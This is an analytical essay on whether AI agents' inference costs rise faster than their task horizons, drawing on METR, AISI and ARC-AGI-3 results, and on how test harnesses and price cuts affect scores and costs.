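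In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. Dividing this hourly cost by a person's hourly wage gives f, so Ord and Greenblatt are arguing about the same quantity.

Ord had some reason to expect it to rise. He notes that since GPT-2, models have grown about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Over the same period, horizons grew only a few thousandfold, from a few seconds to a few hours. Cheaper and more efficient computation offset some of this, and the question is how much.

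Ord couldn't answer this from METR's total spending, because METR runs each model until its score stops rising and often well beyond. Instead, he read costs off a chart published with METR's GPT-5 results, which shows how horizons grow with spending for people and for several models. He looked for each model's "sweet spot", where its hourly cost is lowest, and its saturation point, where 10% more money adds only 1% to the horizon.

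| Model and point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work | Fraction of a person's $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, start of its plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 292% |

On these figures, GPT-5 needs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, roughly 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending on inference was driving part of METR's trend.

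He acknowledged the weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which is necessary to support a claim about change over time. METR had also estimated the prices of the newer OpenAI models from o1's price, which may have made them look several times too expensive. This is a serious problem because those models have the highest hourly costs. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others.

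Ord replied to Redwood Research's post the day it appeared, pointing out that models do even better at small budgets than Greenblatt had assumed. In some cases, the horizon grows as the fifth power of spending, so doubling the spending multiplies the horizon by 32. He also observed that a newer model isn't always more cost-effective. The curves for OpenAI's reasoning models cross, and o1 is more cost-effective than o3 or GPT-5 at small token budgets.

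Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show how an agent performs when it is cut off early, rather than the best it could do on a small budget. An agent that leaves an essential step until its budget has nearly run out counts as failing at every lower budget, though it might have worked differently if it had been told the limit. Ord agreed, and saw merit in separating a harmless kind of inference scaling from a problematic one, but wasn't sure Greenblatt had found the right dividing line.

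### One model's curve and the trend across models

Separating the cost of extending one model's horizon from the change between models resolves part of the disagreement. In this invented example, a person again charges $100 an hour, and doubling either model's horizon costs eight times as much.

| | Modest budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour for $5 (5%) | 2 hours for $40 (20%) |
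| New model | 4 hours for $20 (5%) | 8 hours for $160 (20%) |

Across each row, longer tasks cost a steadily larger fraction of what a human would charge, as Ord found. Down each column, the new model does tasks four times as long at the same fraction of human cost, as Greenblatt expects. Between the old model at its modest budget and the new one at its large budget, the horizon grows eightfold and the cost 32-fold, so the fraction of human cost rises fourfold. That rise comes entirely from moving along the row, so it doesn't show that AI is becoming uneconomic.

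AISI's July 2026 analysis found that raising the token cap on its short hacking challenges from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours, and one recent model's from 40 minutes to about four hours. Twenty times the tokens therefore made the horizon six or seven times as long. At that rate, ten times the horizon would take 35 to 47 times the tokens, which supports Ord's point that, for a given model, ten times the horizon takes much more than ten times the tokens.

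The AI still costs little compared with a person, though. In AISI's March tests, a run capped at 50 million tokens cost less than $60, and at the same rate 2.5 million tokens would cost less than $3. A person at $120 an hour would charge $1,680 for 14 hours and $240 for two. As a fraction of the person's charge, the AI's cost nearly triples, but only from about 1% for the two-hour task to under 4% for the 14-hour one.

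The trend across models looks quite different. AISI had deliberately held its earlier tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results would be comparable over time. Even under that cap, horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold a year. Ever larger budgets can't explain this, because no run could exceed the cap. (Older models may have stopped well short of it, so actual use could still have risen somewhat.)

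For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with the small fixed budget. If the 4.7-month figure also holds for those models, their horizons doubled every 2.9 months on the larger budget, or grew about 17-fold a year. The extra growth is the joint effect of better models and more tokens, and dividing the credit between them raises the same problem as any other split between model and spending.

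AISI also compared the number of tokens a task needs with the time it would take a skilled person. For each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens by any model. Tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that would take a person ten times as long needed five to ten times as many tokens. That is close to Greenblatt's straight line, and if anything a little better for the AI.

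The relationship may be steeper than this, for two reasons. In AISI's own rounded examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions, which is about a thousandfold increase for a task sixty times as long. The data also include only tasks that some model solved, and the long tasks that models solve may be the ones that need few tokens.

### Do costs double faster than horizons?

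Ord and his critics accept the same test. Ord explained that if agents do tasks three times as long each year and their costs also triple, they remain the same multiple of human cost. A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposed simply checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons. If costs double every c months and horizons every m months, the fraction changes each year by a factor of

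2^(12/c − 12/m).

With task horizons doubling every four months and AI costs doubling every three months, AI's cost as a fraction of human cost doubles each year. An AI that starts at 5% of the human cost therefore matches it in a little over four years. If AI costs double only every six months, the fraction halves each year instead.

According to METR, time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Costs per task would have had to grow more than sixfold in those nine months for the fraction to rise.

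The early evidence on costs shows how much runs cost at particular times, not how costs changed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, priced human work at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have charged. By September 2025, METR was allowing about 8 million tokens per run. Even so, in an interview recorded that month, AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein estimated that the AI was at least ten times cheaper than an expert on the longer tasks.

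A reply to the reader's comment pointed to a fuller analysis of METR's published runs that tracks cost relative to human cost across models. Successful runs on tasks near each model's time horizon typically cost about 3% of the human price, with no upward trend. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons still doubled about every three months.

These figures are far below Ord's because his method divides a spending cap by the time horizon. A high cap helps a model finish a few unusually long and expensive tasks, which raises its estimated horizon, but most tasks cost far less than the cap. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord estimated from the chart that a two-hour task cost $240.

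The lower figures have a weakness of their own, which is that they leave out failures. If a success costs S on average, a failure costs F and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is

S + F(1 − p)/p.

At the 50% horizon this comes to S + F. Suppose a successful run costs $5 and a failed run continues until it hits a $50 cap. Each success then costs $55 with failures included, and on a task worth $100 the fraction is 55% instead of 5%. In METR's data, including failures raised the median costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3 but made little difference to those of most other models. The analysis had to estimate costs from token totals and list prices, and METR ran different models in different harnesses.

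For software tasks of up to a few hours, it is therefore fairly clear that costs have not doubled faster than horizons and that Greenblatt's guess about 2025 was better than Ord's. Ord's warning could still prove right for much longer tasks. In AXRP's interview, Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learn to use more test-time compute, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

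METR (2026) gave AI agents the open-ended task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. METR used interviews with two prolific contributors to estimate that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much for the same money. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,000, in runs that cost more than $10,000. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise and vanished when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, but beyond their horizons a person would have achieved more for the same money. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second $1,000 buys less progress than the first.

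Computing time for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the cost. METR thinks its agents used this computing time wastefully.

### Whose price?

The fraction also depends on which person the AI is compared with. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of METR's own code repositories to outside contractors and to the people who maintained the code. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. At $143.61 an hour, that comes to $12 for the maintainer and $194 for the contractor. If an AI did the fix for $10, it would cost 84% as much as the maintainer but only 5% as much as the contractor.

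This matters less for the trend. If every human price is too high by the same factor, the fraction is wrong for each model but still rises or falls at the same rate. The trend is wrong only if the error changes with task length, which it may well do. METR's times come from successful attempts, and on the longer tasks its contractors often succeeded less than half the time. A client who also had to pay for the failed attempts would find people more expensive on those tasks, which would make the AI look better.

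Somebody also has to check the AI's work. Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge a submission, or about $8 of their time. That is small compared with the cost of a day's work, but it is most of the price of a five-minute fix, and the client pays it even when the submission fails.

Nobody can say how many hours a mathematician would need, or what they would charge, to prove a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. For such work, the model's cost can't be expressed as a fraction of the human price, and a rising bill could mean harder problems or poorer value. At most, an evaluator can run old and new models on the same problems at several budgets, which shows whether the new model needs less money to solve what the old one already could. For problems that only the new model can solve, the evaluator still has to judge whether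 the answer is worth the money.

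## Whether the test setup held the model back

Scores also depend more on the harness in long tasks than in single short questions. Over hundreds of turns, the harness determines what the model can still see of its earlier work, how long the run may last and how many answers count. A bad harness can push the score well below what the same model could reach with a better one. "Unoptimised" here means that the setup lowers the score, rather than that it raises the cost. This issue arose with o3, whose prompt OpenAI staff had hardly worked on. The best-measured case is ARC-AGI-3, on which the same OpenAI model scored 70% in one harness and 100% in another.

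### How a harness can lower a score

A language model's only record of earlier calls is the text in its input. Some harnesses keep a reasoning model's replies but discard its private reasoning, so its next input shows what it did but not the plan behind it. It then has to work out a plan again and may produce a different one.

The model's history may eventually outgrow its context window. A harness that then drops the oldest text, instead of summarising it, can delete a discovery the model has been relying on. Entrants in the 2026 ARC Prize contest tried other ways around the limit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which they can still use when a new context window begins. The system in the contest's best paper, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, kept a complete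 record and let the model search it with code, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Time limits make scores depend partly on speed. Frieder's agents had nine hours on one graphics card for ARC-AGI-3, so Frieder worked hard on speed, for example by storing earlier computation so that the model didn't have to reprocess the same text after every tool call. Slow inference usually only makes a run more expensive, but here it would also have lowered the score. Time limits on single requests can have the same effect, and ARC Prize finds that requests time out more often at high reasoning settings. According to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize omits some results for this reason, but when it lists an incomplete run, it marks the remaining tasks as incorrect.

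A harness that accepts only one answer hides any later corrections, such as those that models made on Humanity's Last Exam in the AI Security Institute's tests.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark of the same name, which ARC Prize released in March 2026. It uses small games, whereas the earlier versions used puzzles that the solver sees all at once. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the contest.

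The score depends on how many actions the player takes, not on tokens. For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who finished it on first seeing the game, ranks them by number of actions and uses roughly the middle one as the human baseline, h. A model that finishes the level in a actions earns

S = (h/a)²,

up to a cap slightly above 100%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, it earns 25%, and with ten times as many it earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished. In a five-level game, a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

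Because of the square, a model can triple its score just by using about 42% fewer actions on the levels it could already finish, without finishing any new ones.

ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a human on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing at that point would earn only 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on level 2 can't attempt the later levels, which carry most of the weight, and can lose far more than 4%.

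People can solve every game in the set. When the benchmark came out, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

The next two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, and examines 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why. That analysis prompted OpenAI to look at the attempts of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. At first OpenAI also saw the model think for a long time about each action and make little progress, but its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the confusion to the harness.

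ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Most of that text was grids, each 4,096 characters long at one character per cell, so the history had room for about 42 of them. A person takes about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so even a model that played as efficiently would have lost the start of the level before finishing it.

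OpenAI reran Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises the history when it gets too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth as many output tokens, which is roughly 17 times as many points per token. OpenAI says this is because Sol no longer had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. With the new settings, Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

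More thinking can't explain the gain, because Sol produced much less output. It is less clear whether its total input rose or fell, since keeping the reasoning makes each input longer but fewer actions would mean fewer inputs. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so the change moved Sol from far below that average to ten points below it.

### Astra in two harnesses

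By September 2026 ARC Prize was testing models in two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve private reasoning and compact long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both on the semi-private games, at several levels of reasoning effort:

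| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in score | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | +35.9 points | −34% |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | +39.1 points | −51% |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | +45.1 points | −54% |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | +59.8 points | −60% |

The weights were the same throughout. Compute fell when the harness changed, so extra compute can't explain the higher scores. The dollar totals might exaggerate the saving, because a stuck model keeps adding costs until it reaches its action limit. But in the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning effort in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens and were 3.66 times as fast.

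In the Standard harness, Astra cost less to run at higher reasoning effort because it needed fewer actions, which saved more than the extra reasoning cost. Its highest score therefore came at the lowest cost. The harness also made less difference at higher reasoning effort, so the extra reasoning seems to have made up for some of the lost memory.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights another row of ARC Prize's results. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. This is odd if discarded reasoning was the main problem, because that setting should leave hardly any private reasoning to discard. The adapter may help mostly by preserving the rest of the history, or Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies.

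Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapter in November and 70.3% in the Standard harness. The weights were the same, so the 29.7-point difference comes from the setup. Faisal gives no token counts or costs for these runs, but if GPT-6.2 behaved like its predecessor, it used less compute in the adapter than in the Standard harness.

### A comparison across both changes

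OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% score. Many people, including TNW, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later pointed out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The 92-point rise combines a new model with a new harness, and each one's share depends on which is changed first, just as it does when dividing a gain between model and spending. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 55 points and the harness for 37. Calculating the other order requires Sol's semi-private score in the adapter, but ARC Prize lists only its Standard score. If the adapter tripled that score, as OpenAI's settings did on the public games, Sol would have reached about 22%, which would attribute 15 points to the harness and 77 to the model. In either order, Astra has a large advantage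 over Sol, and the harness accounts for less than half of the rise.

That estimate applies a ratio from the public games to the semi-private ones, which is risky because ARC Prize has described the two sets inconsistently. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier. In its current policy, ARC Prize calls them harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set, but Sol scored higher on the public set.

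### A common harness or the developer's own

ARC Prize originally refused to use special harnesses for its official scores. It wanted to test a model as it would a person who walks into the testing centre without preparation. A harness written for the benchmark can contain a lot of human advice, and the score then partly measures the people who wrote it. To show the extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

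ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

This is a good reason to reject a harness that contains game strategies, but a weak reason to reject OpenAI's. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Near-perfect scores on 55 semi-private games are also very different from the Duke harness's success on one game and failure on the next.

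OpenAI argues that its models should be tested with the settings it uses to train and deploy them. TNW objects that the 99.9% score belongs to "an assembled system", while OpenAI sells a model. But TNW also notes that any developer can turn on the same features, so customers can buy what ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize's stated aim of giving people and AI systems the same testing procedure also supports OpenAI's argument, because the people who set the human baseline remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier.

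Comparability is the better argument for a common harness. If each company brings its own, a difference between two scores may come from the companies' software. The choice can even change which model comes first:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Standard scores come from Faisal. Fable's adapted score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, but a score so far above 81.2% presumably comes from an adapter. The three models are 31 points apart in the Standard harness but within 2.5 points of each other in the adapted ones. ARC Prize publishes single runs, and GPT-6 Astra's adapted scores varied by 1.5 points between the medium and max settings in no clear order. The adapted scores are therefore too close to the maximum to rank these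 models reliably. The Standard scores do separate them, but they partly measure how well a model takes notes for itself.

The adapted score is better evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games, because a general memory feature can't supply rules that the model never worked out. But to show that one model is better than another, evaluators should run both in the same harness or, if they can't, in each available harness.

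Since Astra, ARC Prize's policy has been to report and label both results, saying they measure different things. But its *Results* page gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, without a label. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, which could lead readers to make the mixed comparison that TNW had to correct.

Techniques that start in the harness can also become part of the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that developers would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products, and gave chain-of-thought prompting as an example. Outside researchers first prompted models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built this into o1. Retained reasoning and compaction seem to be moving from harnesses into developers' products in the same way.

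### How to measure the effect of a setup

An evaluator who suspects a harness is holding a model back should first make sure the weights stay fixed. One of Frieder's contest submissions, for example, switched to newly trained weights six hours into the run, so its score can't be attributed to a single model.

The next step is to change one setting at a time. OpenAI's threefold gain came from two settings together, and separating their effects takes four runs: with neither setting, with each one alone and with both. If Sol scored 25% with retained reasoning alone and 18% with compaction alone (both figures are invented), retained reasoning would add about 12 points without compaction and 20 with it, so the benefit of one setting would depend on the other. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) used a similar design on ARC-AGI-3. It tested four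 versions of an agent with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort, for 16 combinations. The logs also need checking, because a setting may not take effect. In that study, the agent sometimes restarted a level although it had been instructed not to.

Evaluators should report the tokens and cost of every run. If a new setting raises both the score and the token count, the evaluator should also run the old setup with a larger token budget, because the extra tokens alone might have produced the gain. A spending cap can also distort the comparison. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, which all the Astra runs in the table exceeded. A limit of $20,000 would have cut short all four runs in the Standard harness but none of those in the adapter.

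Differences as large as Astra's are obvious from one run each, but smaller ones are not. If a whole run's score typically varies by three points through chance, the difference between two single runs varies by about four. Averaging five runs on each side reduces that to about two. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports mean scores and costs over repeated runs, and warns that the direction of a difference doesn't show that it is statistically significant.

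The same study repeats its comparisons on a second benchmark, AGI Maze, which has 106 targets. An agent gets full marks if it reaches a target within 70% of the permitted steps. After that, the score falls quadratically, to 49% for an agent that uses every step. The 70% threshold is a practical choice, not a measured human baseline, so points on the two benchmarks aren't equivalent. But if a setting helps on both, the benefit is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one test.

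A second benchmark also helps to separate general settings from ones made for a particular test. The distinction matters for GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which were 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two product settings and 95.35% in Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Zeng and colleagues did not change Sol's weights, so the model could evidently do much more than it did in the official test. But Schema, unlike OpenAI's settings, also supplies a method that suits games with fixed, hidden rules.

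Schema's score also includes second attempts. Sol first played every game at the extra-high setting. If it scored below 80 on a game, it played that game again at max, and the team kept the higher score. This raises the average even if the max setting is no better than extra-high. For example, a model that scores 90 on a game half the time and 40 the other half averages 65 with one run, but 77.5 if it replays the game once after scoring 40 and keeps the better result. The second attempts can't account for most of a rise from 13% to 95%, but an evaluator comparing harnesses should give both the same number of attempts.

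A later paper on the harness, *Schema* (2026), tested it on three benchmarks. It also removed parts of the harness one by one on the ten public ARC-AGI-3 games that take people the most actions. Long games strain memory the most, so they are a sensible place to look for the effects of removing parts, but those effects may be larger than in short games.

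## Whether unoptimised inference inflated the cost

When people called o3 "unoptimised" in December 2024, most meant its cost rather than its prompt or harness. A LessWrong commenter forecast that the cost of such results would fall by orders of magnitude within months. ARC Prize has kept testing new models on ARC-AGI-1, so we can now check how long it took for o3-preview's two scores to become cheap to reach.

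### The forecast, two years on

The table gives the lowest published cost per puzzle found for each score.

| Date | Cost of 75.7% | Cost of 87.5% | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $27 | $4,560 | o3-preview, with 6 and 1,024 attempts |
| April 2025 | not on sale | not on sale | best released model was o3, at 53% |
| December 2025 | $11.64 or less | $11.64 or less | GPT-5.2 Pro, at 90.5% |
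| November 2026 | no cost listed | no cost listed | small models such as Inkling 2 Small, at 96.5% |

By the spring of 2025 the forecast was failing. The released o3 was much cheaper than o3-preview, but it scored only 53%. That was the highest score of any publicly available model ARC Prize had tested, so nobody could buy a score of 75.7% at any price. LGS, the sceptic in the original exchange, had talked about five months, and OpenAI's released o3 models stayed near 60% for longer than that.

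The cost per correct answer fell from about $36 with o3-preview's six attempts to $0.82 with the released o3 at its high setting. But the released o3 was cheaper partly because it failed the harder puzzles, and the forecast was about problems that only the new system could solve.

A year after the original test, the forecast looked much better. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes ARC Prize's announcement that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. ARC Prize called this an efficiency improvement of about 390 times. That is orders of magnitude, though it took twelve months. For the lower score of 75.7%, the same result shows only that the cost fell by a factor of at least 2.3, from $27 to $11.64. An ordinary version of GPT-5.2 may well have reached that score for less.

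The 390-fold fall also depends on which price ARC Prize used for the old runs. It had switched to o3-pro's price that same month. At the o1-pro price it had used until then, the fall would have been about 2,900-fold, and at the original o1 price about 290-fold.

By November 2026, small models had passed both scores. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 96.5%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89.0%, while Inkling 2 Mini, at 84.5%, passes only the lower one. The list gives no costs, but a small model is unlikely to cost as much as o3-preview did. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, it would cost $27 per puzzle only if it used 27 million tokens. If it used 56,000, the length of one o3-preview attempt, it would cost about six cents. The forecast had therefore very probably come true for both scores by then, but it took longer than the "within months" it predicted.

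Chollet's forecast in the original ARC Prize report was more cautious. He expected cost-performance to improve dramatically over "the next few months and years", until it could compete with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. His forecast has held up better, although GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice as much as a person.

### Why a cheaper score says little about o3

*OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* describes the fall from $4,500 as a stark gain in computational efficiency. It is a gain in the efficiency of the best available system, which is not the same as a discovery that o3-preview had been running wastefully. The price of an answer is a product of several things:

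C = k × n × f × u × (1 + m)

Here k is the number of attempts, n the tokens per attempt, f the computation per token, u the provider's cost per unit of computation and m its profit margin. A better model needs fewer or shorter attempts. A smaller model, perhaps one trained on a larger model's outputs, needs less computation per token. Faster software and cheaper chips reduce u, and competition reduces m. If each of the five factors fell to 1/3.3 of its original value, the price would fall 391-fold, even if none of them had been far too high at the start.

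Only savings that were available with o3-preview's own weights would show that its inference was unoptimised. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so nobody outside the company can measure those savings, but the published figures do limit how much of the fall could have come from cheaper tokens. ARC Prize's $4,560 assumes $80 per million tokens. OpenAI later sold the released o3 for $8 per million output tokens, and at that price the two o3-preview runs would have cost $2.68 and $456 per puzzle. (This is probably too generous, because the released model was smaller.)

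The further 39-fold fall, from $456 to $11.64, has to come from using fewer tokens. At $8 per million, $11.64 buys about 1.5 million tokens, whereas o3-preview used 57 million per puzzle in its large run. GPT-5.2 Pro is a premium model, unlikely to have cost less than $8 per million, so it probably used fewer than 1.5 million. The forecaster had said that the prediction depended on needing fewer attempts, and something like that did happen, but a year later and in a new model.

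A modest improvement in a model can cut the cost of an old score enormously. Suppose a model gains b points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a newer model scores d points higher at every budget. The newer model then reaches the old score with

10^(d/b)

times less compute. o3-preview gained only 5.3 points per tenfold increase, so a model that was 11.8 points better at every budget would save a factor of about 170. If the older model had gained 15 points per tenfold increase, the same improvement would save a factor of only six. The $4,560 score was so expensive because it came from the flat part of o3-preview's curve, and for the same reason it was easy to undercut.

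Newer models may also be more familiar with this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) believes that companies' models are now overfitted, intentionally or not, to the format of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In one trace, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize couldn't say how much this helps. o3-preview had also trained on ARC puzzles, so comparing it with newer models isn't clearly unfair, but some of the fall in cost may not carry over to other tasks.

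There is some direct evidence of waste. ARC Prize found that when the released o3 solved a puzzle at both its medium and high settings, the high setting consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer. In a more extreme case, ARC Prize reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved a puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. A user who knew in advance which puzzles were easy could save most of the money spent on them by using a low setting. Usually nobody knows this in advance, and a low setting would fail on some of the harder puzzles.

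### The same model for a fifth of the price

The best test of whether unoptimised inference inflated the cost is a case where the weights stayed the same. On 10 June 2025, eight weeks after releasing o3, OpenAI cut the model's price from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. Willison records that this was for "the very same model", and that an OpenAI employee credited the engineers who had been optimising inference. OpenAI gave the same explanation in its own post, which appears in Ground News' *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3*, and also said the model was unchanged.

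If engineering accounted for the whole price cut, the released o3 had been costing five times as much as it needed to. That would be evidence of unoptimised inference, but a fivefold excess is well short of orders of magnitude.

Some of the price cut probably came out of OpenAI's profit margin. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered nearly the same performance as o3 at a quarter of the cost, according to Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80% in direct challenge to Gemini* (2025). OpenAI's new output price of $8 was just below GPT-4o's price and the $10 that Google charged for prompts of ordinary length. o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests that they may be similar in size. If they are, a token from o3 should never have cost much more to produce than one from GPT-4o, and much of the original $40 was a premium for a better product.

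o3's price cut was also unusual. If developers regularly launched models before optimising them, and passed the savings on, the price of a typical model would drop steeply in its first year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested this with 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. Following each model's own price from month to month between January 2025 and July 2026, Zhu found a fall of only about 7% a year.

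*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used the same method and found that prices fell 14% a year. When the study weighted models by how many tokens people bought, it found that prices rose by about 11% a year, because two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had launched at promotional prices that later increased.

A company can keep savings as profit instead of lowering its posted prices, so these studies don't prove that running costs stayed flat. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* measures computing capacity rather than prices. Over a year, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. The gain could come from better software or from chip improvements other than raw speed.

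LGS had allowed that GPT-4 might become up to ten times cheaper to run. LGS was therefore closer to the truth about the cost of running a given network, while the other commenter was closer about the cost of getting a correct answer, given enough time for better models to arrive.

### The price of thought

The o3 forecast concerned one system, but the cost of a fixed score has fallen quickly across many benchmarks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token of reaching a given score fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. But price per token can mislead when models differ in how many tokens they use. If a new model's price per token is a tenth of the old one's but it uses ten times as many tokens, it costs the same to run.

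Epoch AI's later study, *The plunging price of thought*, deals with this by measuring the cost per question. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the method in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The researchers worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on a benchmark at different dates over three years. The model or reasoning setting used could differ each time. They did this for five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games such as chess.

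The cost fell by an average of 47% per quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year. It fell faster in mathematics, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, and more slowly on the games, by a factor of seven to ten. Gundlach and colleagues had found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, so the two studies roughly agree.

The cost of reaching a score also falls faster when the score is new. It falls at a rate of 75 times a year when a model first reaches the score, but only 4.7 times a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for being first, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. o3-preview's 87.5% was a new score, so the study suggests its cost would fall steeply in the first year, but 390-fold is still five times the study's typical rate for new scores.

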